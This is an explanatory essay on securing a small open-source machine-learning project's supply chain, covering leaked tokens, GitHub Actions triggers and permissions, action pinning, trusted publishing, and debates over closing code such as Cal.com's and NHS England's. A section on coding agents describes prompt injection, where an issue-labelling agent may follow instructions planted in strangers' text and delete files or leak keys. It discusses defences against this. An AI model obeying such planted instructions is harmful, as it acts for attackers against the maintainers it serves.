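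People also paste secrets into bug reports, which often include logs and settings. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *IssueGuard*, asked 50 people to submit ten reports each and look out for secrets. Each participant checked five reports by hand and five with a browser tool that highlights secrets as the user types. When checking by hand, 66% of participants missed a secret and submitted it, even though they had been told to look for secrets.

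Such tools often raise false alarms. On the researchers' test set, about half the alerts from two popular scanners were wrong, while the new tool was right 92% of the time. But on 178 other repositories, only 51% of the strings its model flagged were real secrets. A maintainer who installs a scanner should expect to dismiss many of its warnings.

Ilse can install a small program that deletes a notebook's saved output each time she commits. She and each of her colleagues have to install it on their own computers, because a check on GitHub would start only after the output was public. This is a sensible precaution given how often notebooks leak, but it hasn't been tested.

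A company can't change settings on its employees' personal accounts, but it can search their public repositories, with their knowledge, for its own keys. It can also issue each person a separate key that expires and gives access only to what that person needs, so that a key left in a forgotten side project exposes less.

### Replacing stored publishing keys

Scrivenet already uses trusted publishing for PyPI, so Ilse has no long-lived publishing key to leak. GitHub lists npm, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the other indexes that support trusted publishing, and many cloud providers accept the same kind of short-lived identity. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials the most effective single step against these attacks.

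In the first wave of the Ultralytics attack, the project's own workflow published the malicious package, so trusted publishing couldn't prevent it. The second wave used a leftover PyPI token, so a maintainer who adopts trusted publishing should revoke the old token the same day.

Trusted publishing also gives users a warning sign. If a package that normally uses it suddenly stops, somebody may be publishing with a stolen key, and GitHub says the community investigates such changes. GitHub doesn't say how many packages use it, but InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes adoption as uneven.

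npm has gone further with staged publishing, an option since May 2026. A workflow can upload a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. This would stop a release that nobody on the team had planned. It may not stop a tampered build of a planned release, because the maintainer is expecting that version and may approve it without inspecting the finished package.

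### Limiting what a stranger's run can do

A workflow run that a stranger can influence should have no access to secrets and no permission to change anything. Maintainers can make the workflow token read-only by default across the repository, then grant write access to the few jobs that need it.

Datadog's repairs after the hackerbot-claw attack are a useful model. Sharma reports that the company allowed only members and owners to start the affected workflow and gave eight workflow files read-only permissions. It also moved outsiders' text out of its commands and into environment variables, where the machine can treat it as data.

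Maintainers should also require approval before workflows run on any outside contributor's pull request. By default, GitHub requires it only for first-time contributors, so correcting one typo was enough to avoid it at PyTorch. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* warns that teams wrongly assume this approval also protects workflows that use `pull_request_target`. It is safer to stop using that trigger.

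An owner can now enforce that choice with rules that specify which events may start workflows and who may start them. GitHub (2026) introduced these rules as a preview in June 2026 and has since made them generally available. Ilse could forbid pull_request_target across the organisation, so that a colleague who copies an old workflow can't bring it back by accident. The rules have a trial mode that reports what they would block.

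Testing and publishing belong in separate workflows. The tests run code that outsiders wrote, while the release job can send code to the project's users, so the two shouldn't share secrets, stored files or a machine. A second person should review any change to a workflow file. Maintainers can enforce this with branch protection, which stops anyone from changing the main branch without an approved pull request.

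If the tests need graphics processors, the company can rent a machine for one job and destroy it afterwards. Had PyTorch used such machines, Khan and Stawinski could not have waited on one for a later job, but they could still have taken anything their own job could access.

GitHub is also testing a firewall that logs a run's outbound connections, and it plans to add blocking later. The log could reveal a program that sends secrets to an unfamiliar server. The firewall would help much less against "Comment and Control", in which the stolen secrets leave through GitHub itself.

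### Coding agents with less to lose

Ilse's issue-labelling agent has to read strangers' text, and she can't be sure it will ignore any instructions there. She can limit what it can do if it follows them, as ambient-code/platform did by restricting Claude's tools. Sharma notes that the project had otherwise departed from Anthropic's documented set-up, which uses the ordinary pull request trigger and read-only access, and doesn't let every GitHub user start the agent.

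Maintainers can also keep keys away from the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a system in which the agent specifies a connection by name and a separate program adds the key to the request. An attacker who gets the agent to print every secret it can find won't get the key, because the agent never has it.

The researchers ran 16 checks on their own company's product, such as searching the agent's environment for keys and sending requests to unrelated sites to see whether they included a key. The product passed every check. That is encouraging, but the test covered only two connections, and the researchers had an interest in the result.

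Hiding an agent's key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. An agent that is allowed to delete files through a connection can still delete them on a stranger's instructions. A maintainer would still have to restrict the key's permissions and require a person's approval for any action that could do harm.

### Why pinning can fail

When attackers moved the Trivy action's version tags in March 2026, workflows pinned to an earlier commit kept running the earlier code. But pinning an action to a commit does not pin the other actions it may load, and GitHub (2026) acknowledges that these are hidden from the person who pinned the first one.

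The route to agentkit included an example. The action eslint-changed-files loaded reviewdog's setup action, whose "v1" label the attacker had redirected. Suppose a careful maintainer had pinned eslint-changed-files to a fingerprint:

1. GitHub fetches exactly the version the maintainer reviewed.
2. That version asks for "v1" of reviewdog's action.
3. GitHub looks up where "v1" points at that moment and finds the attacker's commit.
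4. The attacker's code runs, although the fingerprint in the maintainer's file is correct.

A pinned component can still download an unpinned program when it runs. LiteLLM's scanning script installed the newest version of Trivy each time it ran, and pinning the script wouldn't have changed that.

Some tools can also pin the actions that other actions load. *Community Tools Bring Lockfile Support to GitHub Actions* (2025) describes gh-actions-lockfile, by Garen Torikian, which records a fingerprint for every action a workflow uses, directly or through another action. The build fails if a fingerprint changes. GitHub announced a similar feature in March 2026, and Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* says its release is planned for September 2026. Neither tool would cover a program that an action downloads while it runs.

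The owner of an action can make its releases immutable, so that nobody can point a published version label at different code. Users get this protection only if they write the full version number, because a short label such as "v8" can still be moved.

Pinning an action to an exact commit also keeps out improvements. When GitHub made its standard action for fetching code safer in 2026, workflows that used a broad label such as "v4" received the change automatically, but maintainers had to update workflows that pinned an exact commit. Maintainers can let Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, propose new commit hashes. They should distrust a stranger's pull request that does the same, because a malicious commit from a fork may appear to belong to the real project.

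Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. That delay would have kept it from proposing LiteLLM's malicious versions in March and the first ones from Ultralytics, which were gone within a day. The delay helps only if somebody else notices the problem in time, and it doesn't protect a project that installs the newest version directly.

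Few projects pin everything. Mitiga reported the high rate of unpinned actions about seven months after GitHub (2025) gave administrators a setting that makes any workflow with an unpinned action fail. The setting is optional, so maintainers who have never thought about pinning are unlikely to have turned it on.

### Models, packages and old names

Ilse can pin InkLab's model to a commit with one line of code, but only 12% of the applications studied in *Software Dependencies 2.0* specified any model version. She can also keep her own copy of the weights in case the lab deletes them. She should choose SafeTensors files where they exist and leave the model's own code turned off. If the model won't run without that code, somebody on the team should read it and pin the version they read.

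A company that renames an account should keep control of the old name. It can also publicly register harmless placeholders under the names of its internal packages, as PyTorch did after the torchtriton attack. Google scans for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, but these scans protect only its own customers.

An attacker who buys a maintainer's expired email domain can use it to take over the maintainer's publishing account. InfoQ quotes a commenter, lrvick, who bought the expired domain of an npm package's only author for eight dollars. The domain would have let lrvick reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. Maintainers should renew any domain that receives password resets for a publishing account, or move the account to an address on another domain before the old one lapses.

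A signed release lets users check which person or system produced it, but not whether it's safe. TeamPCP's malicious packages carried genuine signatures. In the discussion that InfoQ reports, lrvick argues that authors should sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have done for decades. Another commenter, acdha, replies that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages too. That objection is weaker if the author's key is kept off the build system, but an author who signs a finished package without rebuilding or inspecting it could still sign an altered one.

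### What the platforms changed by default

Many maintainers never open the security settings, so changes to the defaults may protect more projects than new options do. GitHub, which owns npm, made several such changes between late 2025 and summer 2026.

| Change | When | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub takes privileged pull request workflows only from the main branch, so old versions on other branches no longer run | December 2025 | A flaw in the current version |
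| GitHub's standard action refuses to fetch a fork's code in common privileged workflows | June 2026 | Runs that a comment starts, and code fetched in other ways |
| Runs from less trusted triggers can't alter the shared build cache | June 2026 | Other ways to reach a release job |
| npm makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code | June 2026 | An owner who doesn't notice in time |
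| GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs for approval | July 2026 | Private repositories, and attacks it doesn't recognise |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing an update | July 2026 | Projects that install new versions directly |
| npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts without permission | npm version 12, 2026 | Malicious code that runs when somebody uses the package |

GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that the December change was necessary because maintainers who had fixed a flaw on the main branch thought they were safe, but attackers could still start the old workflow from another branch.

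The new rule for fetching code would have blocked the mistake Ilse made when she copied her tests into the labelling workflow. GitHub (2026) lists what the rule misses. Of hackerbot-claw's attacks, it would have stopped the one on awesome-go and probably the one on Trivy, but not those on Akri, Microsoft or Datadog, where a comment started the workflow. A project can also turn the rule off, so a reviewer should ask why whenever somebody does.

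The hold on suspicious runs has the best evidence behind it, since it stopped every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked in the Gheist campaign. According to GitHub (2026), a person with write access has to approve a held run in a logged-in browser session, so a stolen access token isn't enough to approve one. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks for or how often it flags harmless runs. The hold fails if a maintainer approves a run without reading what changed.

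GitHub hasn't published a count of attacks prevented for most of the other changes. These changes probably help because they close routes that attackers have used, but attackers can adapt, as the GhostAction attackers did when GitHub blocked their workflow.

InfoQ points out that the moderate changes apply automatically, while the strongest protections for publishing are still optional. Trusted publishing at PyPI and its equivalent at Hugging Face are also optional. TechRadar's *GitHub is finally tightening up security around npm following multiple attacks* describes a plan to reduce npm's use of long-lived keys by retiring its oldest type of token and limiting others to seven days.

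### The OpenSSF baseline

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, publishes a list of security practices for open-source projects called the OSPS Baseline. On 1 March 2026, just after hackerbot-claw's main attacks, OpenSSF's technical chief linked the Baseline to that campaign. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) recommends many of the measures above, including read-only tokens, review of workflow changes and pinned actions. It also recommends a written incident plan and a public security contact.

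Robinson writes that projects that follow the baseline are "significantly more resilient" to this kind of attack, but doesn't compare them with projects that don't. Mitiga says its recommendations reduce the attack surface "by orders of magnitude", but doesn't measure any project before and after adopting them. The known attacks support the individual measures better than either general claim does. Akri had no check on who could start its workflow, and Datadog's restrictions limited the damage after the attacker got in.

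*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) examined 679 projects and found that those without a SECURITY.md file, which tells people how to report a flaw, scored lower on OpenSSF's security criteria. Careful teams are more likely to write such a file, so adding one may not make a project's code any safer. But the file gives researchers somewhere to send a report, which Khan struggled to find at Cline.

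### A first day for a three-person project

Ilse and her two colleagues have one day, so they should start with the tasks that remove the most risk per hour, which are often the quickest.

Maintainers can rank fixes by how much risk each removes per hour of work. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that somebody will misuse a leaked Hugging Face token within a year. Revoking it takes 15 minutes and removes nearly all of that risk, or about 120 percentage points per hour. Pinning all their actions might reduce a different risk from 5% to 1% but take two hours, which is 2 points per hour. These numbers are invented, but revoking the token would still come first even if they were far off.

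The table applies the same reasoning to the whole project. Except for GitHub's settings, the times are rough guesses.

| Order | Task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke the leaked token and any publishing keys left over from older methods | 15 |
| 2 | Turn off workflows that give strangers' code or text access to secrets or write permission | 15 |
| 3 | Make workflow tokens read-only and require approval for all outsiders' runs | 15 |
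| 4 | Move the release-notes action out of the publishing workflow | 30 |
| 5 | Turn on GitHub's six basic security settings, including a contact for reports | 30 |
| 6 | Pin InkLab's model, choose SafeTensors and turn off its own code | 45 |
| 7 | Search the full history, notebooks and three personal accounts for secrets, and revoke any that turn up | 90 |
| 8 | Require a second person's approval before each release | 60 |
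| 9 | Pin the remaining actions and list what they load | 120 |

This work takes seven hours in total, so three people can finish it in a day and still have time to repair what they break, which will probably be something. For example, test results will stop appearing on pull requests until Ilse rebuilds that feature safely. She can have one workflow run the tests without privileges and a second post the result, provided the second treats the result as text and never runs it.

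The fifth task is to set up the six free settings in GitHub's guide for maintainers: a SECURITY.md file, private reporting, secret scanning with push protection, Dependabot, code scanning and branch protection. The guide says this takes less than half an hour, but dealing with the results takes longer. In a trial of code scanning for workflows, GitHub (2025) detected more than 800,000 potential weaknesses in 158,000 repositories, or about five each. If Scrivenet has a similar number, the team can begin with any that a stranger could trigger.

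The SECURITY.md file can be short, but it should include a contact address, the kinds of problems the team wants to hear about, and what a report should contain. GitHub recommends the file from systemd, a Linux project, as a model, partly because it doesn't promise a round-the-clock response team. Maintainers can turn on private reporting with a single checkbox, which lets researchers describe a flaw without revealing it to attackers.

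Reports should reach all three maintainers, so that one person's holiday doesn't delay a fix. Some will be mistaken, and the number of reports is growing. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* says the company published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still couldn't keep up. Ilse's team could rotate the job of reading new reports weekly, and agree now that whoever is on duty may revoke a key or stop a release without asking the others.

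## Whether publishing less code makes a project safer

Most of the measures on Ilse's list leave Scrivenet's files public. She could instead make the repository private to stop strangers from reading its workflows or opening pull requests. Two well-known organisations closed code in 2026 because they feared what AI models would find in it, and specialists still disagree about whether that made them safer.

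### The case for withholding

MITRE ATLAS recommends two measures that limit what organisations publish. *Limit Public Release of Information* advises organisations to publish less about the AI components of their products. It also suggests withholding office locations, researchers' names and department structures, because an attacker may infer technical details from them. *Limit Model Artifact Release* covers the data, algorithms, model architectures and saved weights that an organisation uses in production, or anything that closely resembles them. Neither entry cites evidence that withholding prevents attacks.

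Publishing less would still deprive attackers of useful information, though. If Scrivenet didn't name its base model, nobody could look up whether InkLab's old account name was free. If the architecture were secret, a stand-in model to practise on would also be less realistic. MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open Technical Databases* adds that attackers may look for such details in papers by the victim's employees. Without employees' names, attackers would also find it harder to know whose personal repositories to search for company keys.

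The workflows matter most for a supply chain attack. Khan and Stawinski used PyTorch's workflow files and logs to plan their route into the project, and Khan studied Cline the same way. Both projects would have been harder to study if their repositories had been private.

Besides hiding code, a private repository keeps out strangers' pull requests and issues. Maintainers can get part of this second benefit while leaving the code public. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes a GitHub setting that reserves pull requests for collaborators, whom the project has already authorised to change its code. Chiang argues that such limits help with floods of poor submissions but not with malicious releases from trusted accounts, like those that spread Shai-Hulud.

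AI strengthens the case for withholding code, because attackers can use a model to study even a small project's code with little effort. The UK's Government Digital Service opposes closing code, but its *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* concedes that source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage.

### Cal.com and NHS England

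Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its production code on 14 April 2026 after five years as open source. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) gave "one simple reason: security". Pumfleet argued that finding flaws used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but that AI can now scan a public codebase systematically, which makes being open source "increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet admitted that closing the code was "not a perfect solution" and hoped the company could reopen it one day.

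The statement describes no attack on Cal.com that began with its public code. Its main example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in what Pumfleet calls the BSD kernel. It's FOSS points out that the flaw was in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and has since been patched. Because AI helped to get an old flaw fixed, the example supports publishing code about as well as it supports keeping it closed.

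According to WhyOps, Gecko Security published critical flaws in Cal.com's hosted service in January 2026 that an AI tool had found. The flaws let attackers take over users' accounts completely. If the tool worked from the public code, an attacker's tool could have found the same flaws, but Cal.com would also have missed a useful warning if the code had been closed.

The closure may also have hidden less than it seems. Pumfleet writes that the production code had already diverged from the version Cal.com still publishes for hobbyists, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data. The public version was therefore a poor guide to those parts even before the closure. Attackers can still read any code the two versions share.

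NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, went further and told staff that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). In the instruction, NHS England named Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of what had changed. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the effect of new AI models.

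In *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post for OpenSSF, Kimmich and John explain that NHS England's decision to hide code followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Hiding code for a few weeks while engineers fix known flaws is probably the easiest kind of closure to defend. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser quoted by Digital Health News, called it "a sensible temporary step" but expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow. Kimmich and John object that NHS England published no threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and what they could gain.

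*Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found that four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May, including at least 152 since the beginning of September. It found no sign of a reversal after six months.

Not every project that closed its code in 2026 did so for security. Saidi, for example, is moving some projects to a commercial licence because few people contribute and AI companies train on the code (*Closing Up*, 2026). Counting closed projects would therefore overstate how many maintainers think secrecy protects them.

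### The case for keeping code open

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Security engineers have since applied this principle to whole systems. For Scrivenet, it means assuming that an attacker has read the labelling workflow and making sure it contains nothing worth stealing. FOSS Force calls Cal.com's decision "security through obscurity", the usual name for relying on a secret design.

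Under Kerckhoffs's principle, engineers shouldn't rely on a system's design staying secret, but keeping it secret may still help. A cipher's designer can put all the secrecy into the key, but a large program also has flaws that its developers don't know about, and outsiders may take longer to find them if the code is hidden.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much that delay matters. GDS thinks it usually matters little compared with whether a flaw exists and how fast the team can fix it, because attackers can also probe running services and analyse compiled programs and dependencies. But GDS attributes this view to "user research" and gives no measurements, so its description of the attacker's advantage as modest is a judgement.

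Terence Eden, who was head of open technology at NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, makes the stronger claim in shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source". FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) makes another common argument for openness, that closing code limits who can help find and fix problems. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the source code helps friendly reviewers find flaws, it must help attackers too.

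A project's safety depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the maintainers respond. Scrivenet benefited from being open when Tom fixed the crossed sevens and Ilse merged his change. Cline benefited much less, because Khan's warnings went unanswered for over a month. A project that ignores reports takes on the risk of public code without the benefit of outside review. GDS advises such teams to find the staff or retire the system, because making the code private wouldn't repair it.

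Closing a repository also doesn't remove existing copies. Eden helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish them. Attackers can still study the old code, so closure hides only later changes. It offers more protection as the live system diverges from the copies, but GDS warns that this divergence also makes a repository harder to reopen. Eden similarly argues in shkspr.mobi's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (2026) that temporary fixes tend to last.

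Scrivenet would gain less from closing its source code than Cal.com did. Cal.com runs its software on its own servers, whereas the clinics install Scrivenet on theirs. A Python package normally contains readable source code, and Scrivenet's weights are on Hugging Face. Making the GitHub repository private would hide the workflows, discussions and future commits, but an attacker could still download the program and the model.

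Publishing less code wouldn't stop an attacker who holds a maintainer's token, because the token also gives access to private repositories. It could even remove a safeguard, since GitHub's hold on suspicious workflow runs doesn't cover private repositories.

Some organisations also have a duty to publish. NHS England's own Service Standard requires new code to be "open and reusable", according to Näder. The withdrawn repositories include code that produces health statistics, and without it outsiders can't fully check how a published figure was calculated. ATLAS's advice is also hard for researchers to follow, because a scientific paper on a new model has to name its authors and describe the architecture.

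### Secrets in internal and public repositories

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It attributes the difference to careless developers who assume that a key in a private repository is safe and put off removing it.

That may be part of the reason, but GitGuardian doesn't explain how it sampled the internal repositories, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. Public GitHub has a lot of coursework, notes and abandoned experiments that never needed a key. Internal repositories are more likely to hold code that runs a business and connects to databases and cloud accounts. Companies may also keep a repository private because it contains secrets, rather than putting secrets in it because it is private.

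Repository size alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose every commit has a 1% chance of containing a secret, regardless of author or repository. A repository with 6 commits has about a 6% chance of containing at least one secret, and one with 39 commits has about a 32% chance. These commit counts are invented, but equally careful developers could produce very different percentages in the same way.

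Even if the whole gap were due to carelessness, it wouldn't show that private repositories are more dangerous. Outsiders can read a secret in a private repository only if they gain access to it. If one private repository in ten leaked, and those with secrets leaked as often as the rest, about 3.2% of all private repositories would expose a secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The two shares would be equal if about 17% of private repositories leaked. This comparison ignores how much damage each key could do, and GitGuardian says internal repositories tend to accumulate the most critical ones.

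Private repositories can also leak in large numbers. GitGuardian describes how a criminal group called Crimson Collective copied data from 28,000 repositories on a server that Red Hat's consultants used, affecting about 800 organisations. The files included API keys, database credentials and details of customers' networks. A company that closes its code should therefore search it for secrets as carefully as if it were public.

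In Wiz's study of leading AI companies, one company leaked a secret despite having no public repositories, while another with 60 public repositories and 28 members had no leak. Wiz thinks the second company probably manages its secrets well, and concludes that leaks are preventable at that size.

Wiz picked out these two companies because they were the extremes of a small group, so they can't show what normally happens to companies with more or fewer repositories. Wiz started from the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub would have exposed secrets. To test that, it would need to compare leak rates across all the companies by size, and allow for differences in staff numbers and security spending. The first company does show that having no public repositories isn't enough to prevent a leak.

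Neither comparison measures attacks. A better test would follow similar projects for several years, some that closed their code and some that didn't, and count the projects in each group that attackers got into.

### What a project can withhold cheaply

Ilse can publish some of the project and keep the rest private. GDS wants code to stay open by default, but tells teams to leave out details such as internal hostnames, network addresses, administration pages and security thresholds when they would make an attack much easier.

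| What the team could withhold | What an attacker would lose | What everyone else would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal addresses and administration pages | A map of where to go next | Almost nothing |
| Old run logs | Names of machines and secrets, and sometimes the secrets themselves | Some help in diagnosing failed tests |
| Production configuration | Details of how the live system is set up and defended | Little, if the project supplies a sample |
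| Workflow files | The triggers and permissions of each run | A chance to spot unsafe settings and check how releases are built |
| Code and weights | Material to study for flaws | The ability to run, repair and adapt the model |
| Evaluation methods | Very little | A way to check the model's claimed accuracy |

The items in the first three rows are good candidates for withholding. Ilse can keep the production configuration in a private repository and set GitHub to delete run logs sooner. She should save private copies of the logs first, because investigators may need them after an attack, as they did with agentkit.

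Her colleagues can also make themselves harder to find. Wiz recommends that new employees create a work GitHub account that doesn't name their employer, and keep personal projects in their personal accounts. This won't hide people who already appear in Scrivenet's commit history.

The last two rows contain most of what makes Scrivenet worth publishing. A clinic needs the weights and the evaluation method to test independently how often the model misreads a dose.

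Open weights are also part of a separate dispute about misuse. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged the US government in July 2026 not to ban open weights. AI safety advocates worry that people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. That concern is much stronger for a model that can write attack code than for one that reads handwriting.

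For anything else a team wants to hide, GDS asks for a short threat model that names the attacker, what publication would add, and a realistic path to harm. A file listing the clinics' server addresses would justify an exception, since an intruder could use it to find the servers and no outside user needs it. The labelling workflow wouldn't justify one, because its path to harm is the unsafe trigger, and once Ilse has removed that, an attacker gains little from reading the file.
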